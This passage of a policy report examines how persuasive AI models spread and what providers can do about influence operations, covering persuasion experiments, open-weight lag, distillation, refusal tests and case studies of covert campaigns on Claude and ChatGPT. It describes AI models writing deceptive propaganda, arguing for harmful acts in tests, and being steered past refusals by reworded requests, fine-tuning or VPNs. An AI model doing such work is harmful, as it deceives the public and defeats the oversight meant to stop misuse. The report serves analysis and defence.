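| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Open | 5.9 | 9.0 |
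| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Open | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 chat, 72 billion | Open | 8.7 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Closed | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Grok-3 | Closed | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Closed | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The August 2024 GPT-4o was not a very demanding benchmark. GPT-3.5, a much older model, was about as persuasive, and the March 2025 GPT-4o was well ahead of the small Llama model even when Llama was used with the reward model.

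The reward model also selected every reply during the conversation, rather than being used to change the Llama model's weights as in ordinary post-training. The system that matched GPT-4o therefore combined a small open-weight model with a tuned copy of GPT-4o running on OpenAI's servers. Someone who downloaded only the Llama model would get the 6-point persuasive effect. The imitation training, which did change the weights, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's effect only to 6.7 points.

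However, the result probably understates what the method can do. The reward model could only choose among replies that the Llama model had written under a single set of instructions, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing among replies written under different instructions would work better. A simpler route to the same level is to use Qwen 1.5 chat, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which scored 8.7 points in the table with no persuasion training. It has nine times as many weights as the small Llama model and so needs more expensive hardware, but its user needs no reward model and no help from OpenAI.

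The reward model helped the closed models much less, by 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so there is less to choose between. If that is right, this kind of training mostly helps weaker models catch up.

### Elections and newer models

The British experiments measured opinions on policies, while a companion study published in *Nature* the same month measured preferences between candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. The conversations lasted three to five rounds, and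 the researchers used 12 models across the three elections. The conversations changed people's preferences between candidates by more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later.

The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which a covert campaign would hide. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison with advertising is indirect, because the advertising figures came from earlier experiments with different people. The models made false claims here too. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn of AI "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

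Chen and colleagues compared conversations with AI directly with campaign videos, in two experiments with 19,145 people in the second half of 2025. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so their figures are not comparable with the persuasion effects above. One policy would let illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Conversations with AI raised support for it by 20 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so part of the difference may reflect the time people spent on the subject. Among the newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted the share by about 19 points, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12.

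In the contest with debaters, which used models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the AI moved opinion by 13.9 points across the first two studies. None of the 275 people who competed in those studies was reliably better than the AI. The AI was also better at getting people to act. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised an average of 6.6 pence more than a control conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more than the control.

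Hosted models have therefore probably become more persuasive since the British experiments of early 2025, though the contest covered only ten issues, which the debaters had chosen themselves. Neither of the newer studies included an open-weight model, so they do not show whether the gap between open and closed models has grown or shrunk. The reward-assisted Llama model's 9 points is close to the elite debaters' result. If the two figures are roughly comparable, an operator without access to the best hosted models could still run one that is about as persuasive as an elite debater in every chat.

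### How long the effects last

A persuader who wants votes needs the effect to last until election day. One month after the first British experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers call this durable, and it is more than many political advertisers could expect, but most of the effect had faded.

Conversation also lost nearly all its advantage over plain text within a month. Some participants had read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The message initially moved opinion by 6.1 points and the conversation by 8.8, but a month later the effects were 3.0 and 3.2 points. The estimate for the message has a wide margin of error, and only one of the experiments made this comparison. If the result holds up, a restriction on persuasive chatbots would still leave people free to use written messages, which any writer can produce and which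 have nearly the same effect after a month. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had already found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one, even without a delay before measuring opinion.

The contest with debaters has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

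All these figures come from one or two conversations. Repetition might make an effect last, but the evidence so far is discouraging for propagandists. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment of November 2026 in which even two months of covert persuasion achieved little. The experiments on paid volunteers probably give an upper estimate of the effect, because it is doubtful that many people would sit through such conversations unpaid.

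### What someone would need to repeat it

Much of what went into the small persuasive model is free. Anyone can download the Llama and Qwen models and the 100,000 sample conversations that taught some of them to chat. The researchers have published their code, their list of political opinions and the wording of their instructions to the models. They have also published their failures, which may be just as useful because someone starting today doesn't have to spend months finding out that imitation training and personalisation are hardly worth the trouble.

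Other ingredients cost money. The researchers have not released the raw conversations, to protect participants' privacy, so anyone who wanted a similar reward model would need to collect their own. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours, which would cost around $170,000 at the $20 an hour Barnes assumed in her own estimate. That excludes the surveys before and after each conversation and the website's fees. This would stop most hobbyists, but the Internet Research Agency reportedly spent as much every four days in 2016. Computing is a smaller obstacle for the 8-billion-parameter model, since models of that size can run on a laptop, although generating 12 replies for each one sent multiplies the work. The 405-billion-parameter model needs data-centre hardware, and the researchers had access to Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer.

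The data are harder to get than the price suggests. Training a reward model requires transcripts of the conversations and a record of whether each participant changed their mind. The researchers had that record because participants agreed to answer the same questions before and after each conversation. Ethics committees had approved the work, and Prolific had supplied the participants. A covert operator could hardly get the same approval, and a recruitment website could turn the operator away if it noticed what the study was for.

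Finally, the researchers depended on OpenAI. GPT-4o held the conversations that the reward model learned from, and the reward model was itself a tuned copy of GPT-4o. OpenAI could have refused to supply either. The three experiments did not test whether an open-weight model could replace GPT-4o in these roles. One probably could, because predicting a listener's reaction from a transcript does not obviously require a particular company's model, and open-weight models have improved since. A replacement might predict less well, and the operator would have to pay for new conversations to find out.

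If OpenAI had refused, this result would therefore have been slower and more expensive to reproduce, but 9-point persuasion would still have been possible because the larger Qwen model needed no reward model. OpenAI had more control over the best performance. The March 2025 GPT-4o was about 3 points more persuasive than anything in the experiments that a user could run without OpenAI, except the largest Llama model with its reward model, which itself relied on GPT-4o. If those 3 points faded as quickly as the rest of the effect, little more than one point would remain after a month.

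## How the capability reaches new developers and users

Outsiders can build their own version of a leading model, download an open-weight model that has caught up with it, train their own model on its answers, or steal its weights. Falling costs make most of these routes easier every year. Restricting one route delays users only until they can get a good enough model through the fastest remaining one.

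### Independent reproduction

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It held back the rest partly because it feared people would use them for disinformation. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quotes the company's "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI then published the larger versions one at a time, a practice called staged release. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the time between releases allowed for study of the risks and benefits of each size.

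| OpenAI's release | Number of weights | Credibility of the text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Not reported |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by Cornell University researchers. OpenAI cited the small difference in scores between the two largest versions as a reason to release the last one.

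By August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full-size version of GPT-2, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. The chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as the withheld version. None of them had published a full-size model, and the restriction held for a while because those who could have broken it chose not to. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, had adopted staged release themselves.

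Soon after the August release, Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, worked with colleagues to publish the weights of their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which OpenAI had not yet released. *OpenGPT-2* pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. They had also built a copy of the training data. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), they put this copy online for anyone to use, and demand surged when chatbots became popular.

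In this route, knowledge passes from the first developer to the next. OpenAI had described GPT-2 in a paper, so the others mainly needed computing power and engineering skill. The skill was a real obstacle. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes a 2019 attempt by another outsider, who got access to Google's specialised AI chips but then ran into one problem after another that was "plainly not documented anywhere". Such trial and error slows developers down only until somebody publishes a working copy.

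OpenAI used the nine months to learn about misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and produced samples for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. The company found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model.

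That could mean that the delay worked, or that GPT-2 wrote too badly to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more coherent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the delay as practice, saying the field would need examples of how to handle riskier research. The case shows that one company could delay public access to its full model by about half a year, as long as several capable rivals cooperated.

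### Open-weight releases

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with an internet connection can download them, so nobody needs to reproduce the model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the refusals built into a downloadable model. Özcan and colleagues report that in July 2025 Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generating models, and that five of its ten most popular were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Only the developer can slow this spread, by delaying publication or not publishing at all. But there are many developers, and one can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

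The best models are usually closed, so the relevant delay is the time open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, tracks this delay with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests). According to the group, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025, it put the lag at three months. People still quote an estimate of 5 to 22 months, but it dates from 2024.

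Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, is an example of such a lag. It scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

How far open-weight models lag behind the best models differs between skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. That summer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months for the same skills, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. FutureSearch cites American government evaluators who found that one DeepSeek model was eight months behind. People who want to run a model on their own computer wait longer, because the most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware. Still, Epoch AI found that models that fit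 on a consumer graphics card trail the best by a year or less.

Each of these figures could be too high or too low. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the first model to reach a given score has often had some luck, and that testers usually run more closed models than open ones. Both would make closed models look further ahead than they are. On the other hand, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. It also predicts that Chinese developers of open-weight models will run short of money, perhaps before the end of 2026, which would lengthen the lag some months later.

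### Distillation

A developer can catch up faster by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Companies routinely do this with their own models. They can also do it to a competitor's hosted model without permission, by sending it enormous numbers of requests and collecting the answers. This copies some of the model's ability even though the weights stay on the competitor's servers.

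Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven companies based in China of doing this to its Claude models since February and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
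| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed Claude's answers off as their own and collected the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models.

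These are accusations by a competitor, based largely on records that only Anthropic can see. If they are right, a company can collect the material for distillation within weeks, and banning accounts slows it only a little. Stronger measures had more effect. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training, and asks suspicious customers to prove their identity. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Because of this displacement, one company's defences protect a capability only if its competitors' defences are about as good. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil the models it keeps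 from the general public.

The copies don't inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on hardly mentioned those subjects. Persuasion might transfer in the same way, but Anthropic gives no results for it, and the campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and long tasks. The closest evidence comes from the British experiments and suggests that persuasion may be hard to copy this way, because training on persuasive conversations barely helped the small Llama model.

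Distillation also brings capabilities to open-weight models sooner, since several of the companies accused of it publish their weights. Anthropic says Zhipu ran a campaign to copy the cyber skills of American models shortly before it released GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI ranks as the best open-weight model for those skills. The timing doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 gained its cyber skills through distillation. But if it did, skills that people could previously use only through a provider are now available to anyone who downloads the model.

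### Theft and leaks

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all its capabilities at once, including the results of secret post-training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Weights can also leak very quickly. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

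Only good security slows theft, and it has to hold at every company with a comparable model. Someone stealing a model for its persuasiveness would want something like the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, whose extra persuasiveness OpenAI has not explained. An intelligence service might find that worth stealing, but most propagandists would not, because they can download a model nearly as good for free. Methods can also spread without a break-in because, as Pilz and colleagues note, employees take what they know to their next job.

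Stealing access is easier than stealing weights. Anthropic describes a criminal who spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from one of its customers. However, the provider can cancel a stolen key, which it can't do with a copy of the weights.

### Falling cost

All of this is getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

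The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors arrive. The table shows how the price of a task that costs $1,000 today would fall.

| Rate of decline | Today | After one year | After two years |
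|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year, the average | $1,000 | $77 | $6 |
| 4.7-fold a year, for an older ability | $1,000 | $213 | $45 |

The slower rate may suit persuasion better, because models reached the level of the August 2024 GPT-4o more than two years ago. Either way, the estimates are rough. Those in earlier studies listed in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about a threefold to a 1,000-fold fall in price a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. In a comment on the article, the reader Nils Lehr objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so their investors may be subsidizing part of the fall.

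Cheaper AI removes an obstacle only for people who lacked enough computing power. A propagandist who wanted to train a reward model like the one in the British experiments would still have to pay people to talk to the AI. The price decline itself is hard to restrict because it comes from better chips, better methods and competition, all of which ordinary customers want.

### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

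Training gets cheaper as well as use. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let i be the money a developer spends on computing, and p the performance of the resulting AI model. The function f_h says how many calculations the money buys, and f_a says how much performance those calculations produce, so

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better training methods get more performance from the same amount of computation. Developers therefore need less money to reach a given level of performance, so more of them can reach it (the access effect). A given amount of money also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead (the performance effect).

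Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a leading company spends $60 million training a model, a smaller company could match that model a year later for $10 million, even if chips got no cheaper. By then, the leader could spend another $60 million and get a model that would have cost $360 million with the old methods. This helps explain how open-weight models can match any given closed model within months and still be about four months behind the newest one.

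Pilz and colleagues conclude from this that large developers will usually discover a dangerous ability first, so a government that watches a few companies gets some warning before the ability spreads, and those developers can use their better models for defence. They assume, however, that developers can use only the models they train themselves. If a leading developer publishes its model's weights, everyone gets the new ability immediately.

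They also note that followers catch up if performance hits a ceiling, or if each improvement takes much more compute than the last. The second condition seems to apply to persuasion, since ten times as much compute added only 1.59 points to the effect in the British experiments. If better methods count the same as extra compute, a sixfold gain in efficiency each year would add about 1.2 points to the leader's effect. The access effect therefore probably matters more here than the performance effect, unless companies keep finding post-training methods like the one behind the March 2025 GPT-4o.

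A small lead could still matter in some settings. Pilz and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who only have to argue better than their opponents. Two election campaigns that sent chatbots to the same voters would be in a similar position. But a covert operator whose audience hears no opposing argument only needs a model that is persuasive enough, not the best one.

### What general benchmarks miss

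The estimates of lag and cost come from general benchmarks. Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, where a computer can check the answer. None measures whether a listener changed their mind, and the British experiments suggest that general ability does not predict persuasiveness well.

The four-month figure could therefore be too long for persuasion if an ordinary level of persuasiveness is enough for harmful use, because the larger Qwen model already matched the August 2024 GPT-4o. But if the most persuasive models lead because of post-training that outsiders can't copy, the figure could be too short. Researchers could settle this by running the same persuasion experiment on the newest open and closed models, as AISI and Epoch AI have done with tests of cyber skills.

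Benchmarks also measure what a model can do, not which requests it will refuse. A weaker open-weight model that complies is more useful to a propagandist than a stronger hosted model that refuses, so open-weight models may already be ahead for the requests that hosted models refuse.

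## What providers can prevent on models they host

Anyone who runs an influence operation on a hosted model must send every request to a company that can read it. The company can block the operator's country, train its model to refuse, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and pass evidence to others. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described covert operations that had used their models. These cases give a rough idea of how much each control hinders an operator, and they suggest that providers are better at exposing operations than at ending them.

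### Blocked countries and identity checks

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, and OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. Operators in both countries got around these restrictions with VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from somewhere else and cost a few dollars a month. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that both operations OpenAI exposed in October connected this way. Some of Anthropic's users also verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers or bought access through intermediaries. Anthropic found that one group selling discounted access to Claude secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole the login details of everyone who signed up.

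A country block also misses operators who work abroad. One of the accounts Anthropic closed belonged to a Russian speaker in Bangui, Central African Republic, who fed pro-Russian stories to a local radio station. Anthropic linked this person to Politology, an influence network that grew out of Russia's Wagner mercenary group. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes invoices showing that Politology had been paying for both ChatGPT and Claude.

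Passport checks would be harder to evade than phone number checks. But a French advertising agency and a Turkish technology company ran two of the largest operations in Anthropic's report, and either could presumably have passed an identity check under its own name. Strict checks would also turn away many people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as Iranian dissidents.

### Which requests the models refuse

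Once an operator has an account, the next obstacle is the model itself, which may refuse to help. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested how often models refuse to argue for harmful positions. Their Attempt to Persuade evaluation measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds, because it would be unethical to test terrorist recruitment on real volunteers.

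In each test conversation, the researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of one of 600 statements. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out rejecting the statement. It also judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The statements fall into six categories, from harmless opinions such as "cake is better than pie" to encouragement of murder and torture.

Every model argued for the harmless statements. Most also argued for conspiracy theories and controversial political opinions, although Claude 3.5 Haiku and two OpenAI reasoning models sometimes refused. GPT-4o refused every direct request for help with plainly harmful acts, such as planning a mass murder, but it tried to persuade someone else to commit such acts in 59 of 100 cases. This finding does not depend much on GPT-4o's role as judge. Its judgements matched human raters' 84% of the time, and its rate of attempted persuasion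 stayed between 56% and 74% when other models played the judge and the user.

In February 2026 the same team published results for newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. The table gives approximate rates for the plainly harmful statements.

| Company | Model in the 2025 test | Attempts | Model in the 2026 test | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 60% | GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
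| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 30% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | Gemini 3 Pro | 90% with little reasoning, 25% with more |

OpenAI and Anthropic showed that a developer can almost eliminate this behaviour, but Google's results show that it can easily return. The researchers had told Google about the problem in 2025, and *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) reports that a later version of Gemini 2.5 complied with requests to argue for extreme positions at a rate more than 50 percentage points lower than earlier versions. Gemini 3 Pro then complied with nearly every request at its low reasoning setting. A provider that wants reliable refusals has to test for them with every release.

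Providers can also weaken refusals by selling customisation. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some hosted models by training them further on their own examples, which it screens for harmful content. Kowal and colleagues got past this screening and fine-tuned GPT-4o. Across five kinds of severe harm, the original model refused between 9% and 39% of the time, and the fine-tuned one at most 2%. Fine-tuning removed the safeguards much as it would on a downloaded model, even though the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers.

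Even a perfect score on these tests would affect few influence operations. The test prompts openly ask the model to argue for something horrible, while most propagandists want material that looks ordinary. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on statements about undermining human control of AI. An operator in Kenya had Claude write batches of 50 tweets, many praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and used the same template to advertise shops. The tweets were deceptive because they were presented as the spontaneous views of many people, not because they praised a minister. A request for tweets alone doesn't reveal how the user will post them, but this operator asked for posts that looked spontaneous, and Claude still wrote them.

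Refusals sometimes removed the worst content. The operator in Bangui wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The propaganda continued, but the refusal may have protected the people the operator had wanted to name. Claude's objection had less effect when the operator used Claude to score the radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. Claude flagged this, but the operator relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and carried on.

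Operators who don't want to negotiate can use a different model. In a student project from January 2026, Begmuratov ran part of the same evaluation on four open-weight models, which produced arguments for conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time.

### Detection, bans and shared evidence

A provider can compare thousands of requests instead of judging each one alone. A social media company usually finds an influence operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic can sometimes see the operators planning the campaign, choosing targets and writing the posts. Seeing this activity also helps a provider connect accounts that look unrelated from outside. In February 2025 OpenAI found a Chinese operation that posted short comments on X and placed long articles on Latin American news sites. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, told Axios that his team could not have linked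 the comments to the articles "without our view of their use of AI" (*OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*, 2025).

Automation makes an operation easier to spot. The French agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 fake news websites from one Claude account, and every request specified the same format, length limits and number of links. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. An operator could avoid such patterns by varying the requests and dividing them among many accounts, but this would require some of the labour that automation had saved. LKM's network still published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, though few real people seem to have read them.

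Detection also depends on outsiders. Anthropic found the Bangui operator after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian activity in Africa, and the Kenyan operator after a tip from OpenAI. This means Anthropic's own systems had not found those accounts first.

After confirming an operation, the provider bans the accounts. To return, the operator needs some time, a new email address and perhaps a phone number, and many operators do return. OpenAI first described a Russian operation it called "Stop News" in October 2024. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that the company banned more accounts from it a year later and found that the operators were also making videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the use of several models as increasingly common. If an operator already has accounts with a competitor,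 a ban may interrupt the work for less than a day.

Sharing evidence partly makes up for this. Anthropic passes account names, web addresses and other traces to social media companies and rival AI developers, and sometimes to governments. The recipients can then remove the fake accounts, which the operator may have spent months making credible, but the AI provider cannot make the recipients act.

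### Three operations on Claude

In the most ambitious of the three, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a platform for manipulating elections, which its own documents called "military-grade". The main target was Malaysia. The company used Claude to write the software, which combined census figures and millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The software also managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X, each put through a warm-up period to look real before use. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The system rewrote real news for a fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

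Claude refused at several points. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to wording that openly described a psychological operation. Each time, the company proposed milder wording and kept building. Training the model to refuse more would not easily fix this weakness, because a dashboard for managing social media accounts is a normal product. Anthropic had to infer the purpose from the project as a whole, which its detection systems eventually did.

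Malaysia Pulse's web address dates from 10 May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers bans up to August, so the fake outlet had at most a few months before Anthropic closed the account. The platform itself may be older. Anthropic does not describe what happened after the ban, but a ban cannot delete software already copied to the customer's machines. The fake outlet would need another model to rewrite its articles, but many models can do that. The publicity may have hurt the company more than the ban did. The company had been seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, and there is no evidence that it got one.

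The Iranian case involved three accounts, each tied to a different state propaganda institution. One institution was running a "cognitive warfare" command room out of a seminary in Mashhad. The operators used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get past Anthropic's block on Iran. Anthropic identified them largely because they were careless. They told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, and some of their documents carried official branding.

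Claude mostly produced manuals, campaign plans, sets of fake personas and databases of people to target, work that Anthropic thinks would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. It also turned reports from Iran's security services into posts in six languages that seemed to come from independent writers. One operator falsely attributed claims to well-known Western research institutes. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its evidence with industry and researchers, but much of the content had spread on Eitaa and other Iranian messaging services. Those services have little reason to remove Iranian state propaganda at an American company's request.

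One person ran the whole operation in Bangladesh. The operator supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and wrote a program that had Claude invent news in Bengali. Each run produced 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 descriptions of pictures for another AI model to draw. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 runs. The operator aimed the resulting videos at rural supporters with limited literacy and noted privately that "no one knows the news is fake".

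The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. Anthropic reports no refusals in this case and gives no starting date. It expects the operator to return with new accounts and has built detection around how the program behaves, which is harder to change than an email address. Banning the accounts could not take back what Claude had already written, and a second program had queued videos for YouTube well in advance.

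In the persuasion experiments, the model talked with the person whose opinion it was meant to change. None of these three operations used Claude that way, but another case in Anthropic's report came closer. Supporters of an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts under his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. It is unknown whether the conversations changed anyone's mind, because a provider sees the transcripts but does not survey the contacts before and after.

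### Two operations on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that reached more people than most operations do and relied less on AI. OpenAI placed one in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it has given so far, and the other in Category Four.

The Russian operation, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators controlled a think tank called the Social Research Center through an invented manager, Mia Clark. The centre hired real researchers in the region, who apparently did not know their employer was Russian and wrote most of its articles themselves. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that the operation also released a fake recording during protests in Bolivia in May, in which a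 water company employee said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The government had to issue a denial.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it for scripts for fake recordings and some fake leaked documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI saw no campaign content in most cases. The ban therefore took away a convenience. The reports were valuable to OpenAI because they discussed wages, hiring and supposed successes, but OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

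The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to online publications about the conflict between Iran and the United States. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the English and write the emails to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of the articles. AI probably did make a difference here. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operation also produced batches of social media comments, which drew little response.

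Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines both ran for months before OpenAI announced the bans. Fact-checkers were dealing with a Dark Clark video in March 2026, about seven months earlier, and the first Bogus Bylines article appeared in July 2025, about fifteen months earlier. The operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout. The Iranian case also shows how little one company can achieve alone. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that one of the seven invented journalists, "Michael Harrison", had already been exposed in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Articles under the operation's bylines kept appearing until October.

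OpenAI gave the authorities evidence on both cases, but it cannot dissolve a think tank or withdraw a published article. In August, it banned Russian accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) that the institute had used real researchers' names on its articles. Closing the ChatGPT accounts could not remove those names.

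### What the companies do not see

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. That number could be low because such operations are rare, because safeguards deter people, or because OpenAI misses most of them. The published cases don't show which explanation is right, because a provider can report only the operations it catches. Anthropic says it chose its published cases because they were notable and novel, so they are not typical even of the misuse it finds.

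The published cases probably make operators look clumsier than they are. The Iranian officials who told Claude their job titles appear in the report, but a more discreet office might still be operating undetected. The reports also omit operators who run their own models and those who use hosted models from providers that publish no such reports. The companies have an interest in seeming vigilant, although both disclose unflattering details, such as the 29 accounts and the long list of things their models agreed to write.

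The bias also affects judgements of harm. Anthropic says that most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement, and that it stopped several operations before they could build an audience. Early detection may partly explain the low engagement. But many of these operations might have failed anyway, as most did before AI, and there is no way to observe how they would have done without the ban.

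### Persuasion in the laboratories' safety frameworks

The controls described so far apply to customers. Leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which commit them to test new models for dangerous capabilities and to add protections if a model crosses a threshold. Developers disagree about whether the frameworks should cover persuasion.

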